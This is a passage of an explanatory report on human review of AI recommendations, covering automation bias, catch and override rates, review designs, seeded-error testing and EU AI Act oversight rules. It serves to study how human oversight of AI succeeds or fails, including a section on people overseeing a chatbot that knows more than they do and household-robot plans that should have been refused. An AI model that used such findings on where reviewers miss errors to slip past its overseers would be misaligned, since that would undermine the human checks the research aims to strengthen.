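The tree also misses errors that the first person and the AI both make, because a second person reviews a case only when the two disagree. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was wrong in 23% of cases. The first person disagreed with the AI's wrong answer in 13% of cases and made the same mistake in about 10%, so more than four in ten of the AI's errors never reached a second person.

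As the AI improves, the blind spot can make up a larger share of its errors. In the earlier invented example, where the AI stops making mistakes on routine cases but not on hard ones, the share of its errors that a person working separately also makes rises from a third to more than half. A confirmation tree with yes-or-no answers would miss all of these shared errors.

An organisation could send a second person a random sample of the cases where the first person and the AI agreed. The agreed answer was wrong in about 15% of such cases in these datasets, so the sample would contain plenty of errors, although the second person may find the same cases hard. The organisation could also have the AI adjusted, since developers can choose which kind of mistake it makes more often. A screening AI that marks more tissue as suspicious would disagree more often with a radiologist who had overlooked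 a tumour, and each disagreement would go to a second reader. The clinic would then have more disagreements to settle.

### Answering before seeing the advice

It takes less work to have one person answer first, then see the advice and decide whether to change their answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's findings along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's.

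The table covers only the findings that radiologists are likely to agree about, because the answer key was the majority opinion of an earlier group of radiologists.

| | AI's findings shown from the start | Own findings first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, radiologist right (catch rate) | 62% | 66% |
| AI right, radiologist wrong (harmful override rate) | 4% | 6% |

Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, answering first caused more errors than it prevented. The AI was right on 94% of all findings. At that accuracy, the radiologists who answered first would catch about 2 more AI errors per 1,000 findings, but would also get about 19 more findings wrong that the AI had right.

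The people who answered before seeing the AI's answers also made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 findings after seeing its answers, and kept their own answer in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. They were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and rated it as less useful. Answering first did not take longer, which had been a concern.

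Other tests of having people answer before seeing the AI's advice have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite three earlier experiments with members of the public. People who answered first relied less on wrong advice in one experiment and were marginally more accurate overall in another, but answering first made no difference in the third. In the later heart-sound trial, participants who judged first caught fewer of the failing AI's mistakes than those who saw its advice immediately. The dermatologists who answered multiple-choice questions before seeing an AI's answers also gave up many of their own correct answers.

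Giving a first answer seems to protect people only if they are willing to stick to it. The veterinary radiologists almost never changed theirs, so they kept their mistakes as well as their correct findings. The participants in the heart-sound trial often abandoned correct answers. The confirmation tree avoids both problems because the person who gave the first answer does not decide who was right.

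### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Warning people that an AI can make mistakes takes almost no effort. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using a simulated medical task like the one in their earlier work on inherited mistakes. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had a disease, depending on which colour was more common. They judged 60 samples with an AI's recommendations and then 25 without. The AI was wrong on all ten samples with one mixture, such as 60% dark and 40% light, and right on the other 50.

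In the first experiment, with 175 students, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table compares participants who read about the AI's errors with those who read nothing about its accuracy. The last two columns cover samples with the opposite mixture, which were about as finely balanced, but the AI was right about them.

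| Experiment | Catch rate, warned | Catch rate, not warned | Harmful overrides, warned | Harmful overrides, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("20% wrong") | 87% | 71% | 7% | 5% |
| 2 (general warning) | 83% | about 70% | 6% | 6% |
| 3 (general warning) | 68% | 65% | 5% | 3% |

In the first two experiments, the warning raised the catch rate by 12 to 16 percentage points, with little sign of more harmful overrides. In the third, which repeated the second with an extra group, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice. The extra group, which worked without AI, got 96% of the same samples right, 28 points more than the warned participants.

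The wording may matter too. Students who read that the AI was "80% correct" caught 80% of its mistakes, a rate between those of the other two groups. "80% correct" means the same thing as "20% wrong", and the difference in results between the two wordings could be due to chance.

Vicente and Matute also argue that warnings help people stop repeating the AI's mistakes once it is gone, but the evidence for this lasting benefit is weak. In the unaided part of their third experiment, warned participants misjudged 15% of the samples that the AI used to get wrong, against 24% of those without a warning and 6% of those who had never had its help. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group that had never had AI help, and the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

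In the third experiment, 81% of participants who weren't warned that the AI made mistakes said they had noticed errors, and on average they put its error rate at 19%, close to the true 17%. They still followed its wrong advice about a third of the time; people can know how often an AI is wrong without knowing which of its recommendations to reject.

The experiments only partly test the harm a warning might do. Anyone who counted carefully could tell which colour was more common, so suspicious participants could confirm that the AI was right. On a harder task, they might not be able to tell, and a warning could lead them to reject correct advice.

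### A reliability rating for each recommendation

A rating that varies from case to case could help people decide which advice to question. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with training in AI to work through six written cases with or without a behavioural nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

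The nudge first showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests. For each case, it also showed them an accuracy score for ChatGPT's recommendation and a traffic-light colour, both based on the average rating from three language models from different families. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone. The plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the nudge probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

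The published result combines all six cases. The nudge may have helped physicians reject the three flawed recommendations, accept the three sound ones, or both. It might even have led them to override some sound recommendations while helping them catch a larger number of errors. Physicians received the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it's also unclear from the trial whether the figure added anything.

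The errors in the trial may have been unusually easy for other models to notice, because people had planted them in ChatGPT's recommendations. Language models often make the same mistakes, so if the three rating models shared one of ChatGPT's own errors, the light could turn green for a wrong diagnosis and make a physician less likely to question it. A trial using ChatGPT's own errors would show how serious this problem is.

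### Arguments for both answers

People tend to look for support for an answer they already favour, so reading the case against it might help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this approach as a way for people to oversee AI systems that know more than they do. In the first of two studies, 192 people answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and grammar in the invented language Lojban. They could question an older OpenAI chatbot for as long as they liked. Half first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers.

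Each participant answered four questions, exactly three of which the chatbot had answered correctly when asked directly beforehand. Participants who had read both arguments got 73% of questions right, compared with 69% for those who had not, a difference that could be chance. Neither group did better than the chatbot's 75%.

However, participants who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate on the questions the chatbot had got wrong, with no matching loss on the others. If the whole 4-point difference came from the one question in four that the chatbot got wrong, their catch rate was about 16 points higher. A good method of review should produce this pattern, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis. Their planned test of whether reading both arguments made people more discerning found no significant effect. Participants who had read both arguments also gave less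 accurate probabilities for their answers.

It was uncommon for participants in either group to catch the chatbot's errors. They answered correctly on 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the chatbot switched to the right answer, so the participant only had to believe it. In 40 others, participants caught the chatbot contradicting itself, pieced the answer together by asking in several ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that such questioning would not work against an AI that makes consistent mistakes.

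In Shi and colleagues' study, people who saw several candidate answers, each with an argument, caught far fewer of a model's mistakes than people who had no AI help. Recchia and colleagues compared two groups who could both talk to the chatbot. Arguments for both sides may be better than ordinary AI help but worse than no help, which would explain why the two results seem to conflict.

People in the second study had more time and could use outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. They all saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of follow-up questions that GPT-4 suggested for checking each answer. Experts thought that for each wrong answer, at least one follow-up question was likely to lead towards the truth.

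The suggestions did not help. Participants who had them were right on 73% of questions, compared with 74% for those without them. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Often fewer than half of the suggested questions on a list were useful, and people who could not judge the answer may not have known which to pursue.

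In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted someone's income or whether an offender would commit another crime, and some saw a language model's written analysis alongside the AI's prediction. In the first experiment, seeing the whole analysis at once or one piece at a time made no significant difference to how often people followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice. But people relied on the AI more appropriately when an algorithm chose which pieces of the analysis to show them. Choosing what to show may therefore matter more than adding text.

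### Extra work, sceptical reviewers and bonuses

Small details of a review task can also affect how many errors people catch. In the experiment in *Bias in the Loop*, half of the people checking the AI's greenhouse gas figures only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the right one. Those who had to type the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

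Participants who had to type a correction also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Accuracy was 68% with typing and 66% without, and the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for participants' characteristics. The extra work had made people less likely to object to the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong. An organisation that worries mainly about missed errors should therefore make objecting as easy as accepting. If needless changes are the bigger problem, asking reviewers to supply a correction may help.

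Participants' attitudes had a stronger effect. About 1,200 of them had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of it caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, and almost any extra suspicion improves accuracy when errors are that common. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion could easily do more harm than good.

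*Bias in the Loop* suggests that its £0.75 bonus, which went only to the most accurate tenth of participants, may have made no difference because it was so small. Participants may also have been trying their best already. A bonus also can't make up for knowledge that a reviewer lacks. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of errors that broke the accounting rules in the instructions. On one table, only 21% accepted the AI's correct figure, which looked wrong to anyone who did not understand a technical distinction.

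Bonuses made no clear difference in Recchia and colleagues' work either. In their first study, half the participants knew they could earn £6 if their way of questioning the chatbot proved useful for training an AI, and they did no better than the rest. In the second, people who joined later could earn $15 for nearly every correct answer, but those without the research suggestions were right 74% of the time, the same as earlier participants who had no such offer. (The researchers did not assign people to the two pay schemes at random.)

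In the experiments on cognitive surrender, by contrast, paying people for each correct answer did affect accuracy when combined with feedback. The feedback could explain the difference, but the tasks also differed. Most people can solve the puzzles in those experiments if they stop to think, so extra effort could reveal the mistake. Extra effort is much less useful to someone who does not know the accounting rule or the law of evidence.

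### Which methods make people more discerning?

| Method | Catch rate | Harmful overrides | Experts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation tree instead of advice | Lower | Much lower | Dermatologists and endoscopists, using old data |
| Answering before seeing advice | Slightly higher in one expert study, lower in another | Slightly higher in one expert study | Veterinary radiologists, physicians |
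| Warnings | Higher in two experiments, almost unchanged in a third | Little change | None |
| Rating for each recommendation | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Physicians |
| Arguments for both answers | Higher, in an unplanned analysis | Little change | None |
| Typing a correction | Lower | Lower | None |

Of the methods in the table, only warnings and two-sided arguments show signs of raising the catch rate without raising harmful overrides. Both results come from students or people recruited online, and both are fragile. In the third experiment, the warning did not help while people were using the AI, and two-sided arguments showed a benefit only when the researchers looked at the chatbot's mistakes separately.

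Among the methods tested on experts, the confirmation tree is the best supported for reducing total errors. It was about 3 points more accurate than AI advice for one group of dermatologists and about 2 points more accurate for experienced endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera). It is a poor choice if the AI's mistakes are much more harmful than the mistakes people make when they overrule it, because the tree leaves more of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

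Case-by-case ratings are the most promising way to help experts tell sound advice from flawed advice, because they give physicians a reason to trust some recommendations and doubt others. Qazi and colleagues could test whether the ratings did this by scoring the three cases with flawed advice separately from the three with sound advice.

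## How much protection does human review give, and how can it be measured?

The protection human review gives is the harm it prevents minus the harm it causes, which can be negative. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health-care research, describes a clinician who checks AI output as the "final filter", but warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. To measure how well a particular review works, an organisation has to decide how much each kind of error matters and then check enough cases to count the errors.

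### Weighing catches against harmful overrides

Suppose the alternative to review is to follow the AI every time. A catch then avoids the harm the AI's error would have done, and a harmful override adds harm that the AI alone would not have caused. The average value of review per case is:

value = (1 − *a*) × *c* × *S* − *a* × *h* × *T*

As in the formula for remaining errors, *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *h* the rate of harmful overrides. *S* is the average harm of the errors the reviewer catches, and *T* is the average harm of the errors the reviewer introduces.

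If an AI is right 95% of the time and all errors are equally bad, human review breaks even when the reviewer's catch rate is 19 times their harmful override rate. This ratio falls to 1.9 if the errors the reviewer catches are ten times as harmful as the ones they introduce, and rises to 190 if the introduced errors are ten times as harmful.

In an invented example, two dermatologists each review an AI's advice on 1,000 suspicious moles. The AI alone is right about 950 of them. Their clinic considers missing a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as bad as removing ten harmless moles.

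| Per 1,000 moles | Dermatologist A | Dermatologist B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | 10 missed melanomas | 20 needless removals |
| Errors introduced | 20 needless removals | 10 missed melanomas |
| Final accuracy (AI alone: 95%) | 94% | 96% |
| Harm avoided | 100 | 20 |
| Harm added | 20 | 100 |
| Value of review | +80 | −80 |

As long as the clinic counts a missed melanoma as more than twice as bad as a needless removal, Dermatologist A's review is well worth having even though it makes the decisions less accurate, and Dermatologist B's review does harm even though it makes them more accurate.

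That weight is a judgement about what matters to patients, so no experiment can supply it. But researchers can report errors of each severity separately and calculate the weight at which review does as much good as harm. People who disagree about the weight can then use the same results. Review also takes staff time, so a small net benefit may not justify it.

### Unsafe plans for household robots

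The closest result from AI oversight is from Shi and colleagues, who gave their raters questions about household robots. The first row below covers all the held-out robot questions, and the second covers detailed plans the robot should have refused.

| | Raters alone | With Sonnet's candidate answers | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all held-out robot questions | 84.7% | 82.6% | 84.1% |
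| Accuracy on detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |
| Unsafe plans accepted, per 1,000 | 103 | 188 | 151 |

Raters who had Sonnet's answers accepted nearly twice as many of the unsafe plans but refused fewer of the safe ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful unsafe plans are. Suppose accepting an unsafe plan is ten times as bad as refusing a safe one. If half of all plans are unsafe, accuracy on safe plans would have to rise by an infeasible 85 percentage points to make up for the 8.5 points lost with Sonnet's answers. If only one plan in 100 is unsafe, a rise of one point would be enough. A test with many unsafe plans can therefore make AI help look worse than it would be in a home where such plans are rare.

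The value of a reviewer also depends on which AI they are reviewing. On tasks that named specific objects and actions, replacing Sonnet's answers with the unaided raters' answers would have prevented a net 46 unsafe acceptances, compared with only 12 for Gemini. An organisation that changes its AI therefore needs to measure the value of review again.

These figures are based on only 11 unaided raters, and the "unsafe" label covers very different dangers. For example, the answer key lists slicing a potato without guidance as a task to refuse, a label that Shi and colleagues call debatable. A count weighted by severity would give such a task much less weight than one that could start a fire.

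### What an organisation should measure

The catch rate and the harmful override rate are the basic measurements, and both should be broken down by the severity of the error. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors might catch nearly all the trivial ones but few of the serious ones.

Both rates also need to be broken down by demographic group, since ordinary reporting is unlikely to reveal differences between groups. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026), the law professor Nicholson Price writes that medical AI errors often go unnoticed. An obvious injury to a patient may reach the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but worse performance for a particular group does not fit the usual reporting channels.

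The two rates also determine how much the final errors overlap with the AI's. The covariance in the joint-failure formula equals *a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *c* − *h*), which is zero when people are right equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. So an organisation that knows *a*, *c* and *h* does not need to measure this overlap separately.

Measuring how much protection multiple reviewers give requires measuring how much the errors they miss overlap. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of an AI's errors. If they miss errors independently, 16% will get past both of them. If they miss the same errors, 40% will, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Measuring the overlap requires giving both reviewers some of the same cases.

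A low catch rate doesn't show why errors got through. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the reviewer's work into steps that can each fail. The reviewer must have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority, time and means to act. If a nurse spots a wrong dose but cannot change it, the final decision is still wrong. Recording whether reviewers noticed a problem, as well as what they decided, would distinguish those who missed it from those who lacked the authority to correct it.

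### Testing under working conditions

Reviewers in an experiment can usually override the AI with a click, but for clinicians, overriding it may bring extra work and legal risk. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a case in which an AI marks a thyroid scan as highly suspicious but the specialist sees a harmless cyst. Accepting the AI's output could lead to unnecessary and potentially harmful care, but rejecting it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking legal liability if the AI turns out to be right. A specialist might therefore accept advice in the clinic that they would reject in an experiment.

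A test of human review should use the normal workload, time limits and consequences of disagreeing with the AI. The law students who reviewed debt cases could take more than twice as long on each case as the court's attorneys do, so the students' catch rate is weak evidence of the attorneys'.

Organisations also need to repeat the test. AHRQ warns that clinicians may lose skill through long reliance on automation, so a catch rate measured in the first month could be out of date a year later. Because few participants in the heart-sound trial recognised that their AI was failing, organisations should test whether reviewers report a decline in the system's performance.

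### How many decisions a test needs

Good AI makes its reviewers hard to test. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, 10,000 decisions contain only about 100 AI errors. Suppose reviewers catch 50 of them. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%, because the margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of AI errors, not the number of decisions. With *c* at 0.5 and *n* at 100, the margin is 9.8 percentage points. The other 9,900 decisions, in which the AI was right, don't help estimate the catch rate, but they do give a precise estimate of harmful overrides.

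| What the test should establish | AI errors needed | Decisions to check if the AI errs in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate to within 10 points | about 100 | 10,000 |
| Catch rate to within 5 points | about 400 | 40,000 |
| Catch rate to within 10 points for a group that makes up a tenth of cases | about 100 in that group | 100,000 |
| An 80% chance of detecting that reviewers catch 60% of errors for one group and 50% for another of equal size | about 390 in each group | 78,000 |

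Grave errors are even rarer. If one AI error in ten is grave, 10,000 decisions contain about ten of them. A reviewer who catches five of those ten could have a true catch rate for grave errors anywhere from 19% to 81%.

The margin of error can hide whether review helps. If reviewers wrongly change one correct answer in 200, they must catch about half of a 99% accurate AI's errors to correct as many as they introduce. But 10,000 decisions would include only about 100 AI errors, too few to reliably tell a catch rate of 45% from one of 55%. These calculations also assume that every decision is independent. If five people make all 10,000 decisions, their individual habits will make the results a less certain guide to how other reviewers would perform.

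Someone also has to establish the right answer in every case, including those where the reviewer agreed with the AI. Estimating the value of review compared with following the AI takes less work, because an auditor only has to check the cases where the final decision differs from the AI's advice. These include every catch and every harmful override. If reviewers override the AI 100 times in 10,000 decisions, and the auditor finds 60 catches and 40 harmful overrides, the review prevented a net 20 errors, with a plausible range of about 0 to 40. The auditor can then weight the 100 cases by severity.

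This shortcut does not give the catch rate, because the errors the reviewers missed are among the 9,900 cases where reviewer and AI agreed. Checking a random 1,000 of those cases helps only a little. Suppose the reviewers caught 50 errors and the sample contains five they missed. They could then plausibly have missed anywhere from about 16 to 116 errors in total, which puts the catch rate between 30% and 76%.

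For bail decisions and other cases with selective labels, an organisation would have to rely on comparisons such as the Dane County trial.

### Seeded errors

An organisation can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting known ones, called *seeded errors*, in their work, rather than waiting for rare mistakes to occur. With 100 seeded errors, it can estimate the catch rate for such errors to within about 10 percentage points, however rare the AI's natural errors are. It can also choose how severe the seeded errors are and plant 100 for each demographic group.

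The test needs cases with correct advice too, because a reviewer who rejected all advice would catch every seeded error. It must also protect the people whose cases reviewers handle. A hospital could use old scans with known diagnoses, or have someone intercept every seeded error before it affects a patient's treatment.

Seeded errors, which are planted to test reviewers, may be easier to spot than natural ones. Swapping a diagnosis for an unrelated disease, for example, creates an obvious mistake, while a good AI's own errors may fall mostly on hard cases. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 seeded errors and also find 40 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to catch, there were 50 natural errors and 10 got through. If reviewers catch only 40% of natural errors, there were 100 and 60 got through. Reviewers' counts are the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell from seeded errors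 alone how many natural errors were missed.

Using the AI's real past mistakes makes the test more realistic, but an organisation can reuse only the mistakes that someone discovered, and those may be easier to catch. It could compare the catch rate for seeded errors with the rate for natural errors in a smaller set of fully checked decisions, though that comparison would have the same wide margins of error.

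Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may change how carefully people look. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, adding 100 planted errors to 10,000 decisions doubles the number of errors. In the simple model by Yin and colleagues, where effort rises in proportion to the AI's error rate, reviewers who knew this would catch twice as large a share of errors, up to the maximum. Adding the same 100 to only 1,000 decisions would raise the error rate from 1% to about 10%. Spreading them over 100,000 decisions would barely change the rate, but getting results would take much longer.

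In a permanent programme of seeded errors, this weakness becomes an advantage, because the extra vigilance is then part of normal work. The measured catch rate stays realistic unless the organisation stops planting errors to save money.

### What the law requires

European law will require human oversight of many AI systems, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 14* page). Reviewers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

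The article also names automation bias and requires developers to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables reviewers to stay aware of their possible tendency to rely on it too much. This may be a weak safeguard if developers only give reviewers a warning, since warnings had inconsistent effects in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law focuses too much on AI providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. An employer that gives its reviewers 20 seconds per case can undo the benefit of a well-designed interface. Laux and Ruschemeier also examine how hard it would be for a court or regulator to enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias.

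Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, under which at least two competent people must separately verify a match before an organisation acts on it. The second check adds less protection if both people see the software's result first and tend to make the same mistakes. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

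As of December 2026, none of these requirements applies. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the delayed dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amending regulation that the EU adopted in 2026 covers systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For some products, the European Commission can also limit the oversight requirements where other EU safety law gives equivalent protection.

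The same amendments allow developers and users of AI to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A hospital or employer may need such data to compare catch rates between groups. But the amendments do not oblige users to look for bias, and it is unclear from the wording whether they allow the data to be used to test reviewers as well as software. Organisations must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

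US rules for medical AI also rely heavily on the human reviewer. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the FDA emphasises giving clinicians enough information to review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgement.

### Should safety depend on individual reviewers?

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), Price argues that reviewing AI advice asks too much of clinicians, citing a growing body of research that shows they are poorly prepared for it. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, his reasons include a lack of training in AI, automation bias and heavy workloads. He also points to an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. Comparing results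 between hospitals could reveal this problem quickly, but a doctor reading one X-ray at a time would have little chance of discovering it.

Price also objects that a qualified reviewer may not be available. Speaking to the University of Michigan Law School, he gives the example of an AI that can do work that once required an eye specialist. It could help patients in places without one, but not if a specialist has to check every answer.

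As long as clinicians review AI, Price wants hospitals to tell them exactly what their job is. Explaining a result kindly to a patient and checking its accuracy are different tasks, and a doctor may be good at the first without having time for the second. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test how well medical AI works with minimal supervision, and experts to audit random samples of its decisions once it is in use.

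Such audits need far fewer cases than a test of reviewers. If an AI errs in 1% of cases, a random sample of 1,000 of its decisions would contain about ten errors. That is enough to estimate that its error rate is between about 0.5% and 1.8%, but far too few to measure what share of errors a reviewer catches.

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, share the concern about relying on clinicians' vigilance but suggest ways to design systems that make it more effective. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on clinician oversight as a failsafe.

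Gaube and colleagues would keep human reviewers but define their work much more precisely. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is close to the severity-weighted value above. Their framework has at least three layers of oversight. For AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist overrides individual mistakes, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients, and a further layer enforces rules and contracts. Each layer can pass problems to the others, so a radiologist who keeps seeing the same mistake can have the AI withdrawn for certain patients.

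Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for writing down what reviewers should look for, when they should intervene and what authority they have. They applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template helped them find a gap in the oversight plan, where two people shared responsibility in a way that might lead each to leave the work to the other. They did not test whether organisations that use the template catch more errors.

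The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, because Price accepts that reviewers will remain for a long time and Gaube and colleagues also want system-level checks. They disagree mainly about whether AI should eventually work without someone checking each decision. Whether it should depends partly on whether the AI's errors have common causes.

Suppose a hospital's AI makes 100 errors in every 10,000 decisions, and the hospital has 333 hours of expert time to check those decisions. Experts could spend two minutes reviewing each decision, or 20 minutes auditing each of 1,000 chosen at random. If review catches 40 errors and introduces 20, it prevents a net 20. The audit would find about ten errors. If five of those come from one faulty scanner, replacing it could prevent about 50 errors in every later 10,000 decisions, but if the errors have nothing in common, the audit would prevent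 almost none.

Audits also come too late for the patients whose cases revealed the fault. A reviewer can stop an error before it does harm, especially if they have information the AI lacks, such as an allergy the patient has just mentioned. Price favours checks by institutions but acknowledges that many smaller hospitals lack the staff and expertise to test AI themselves. Unless someone else tests it for them, removing the reviewer would leave those hospitals with less protection, even if the reviewer caught only a minority of the errors.
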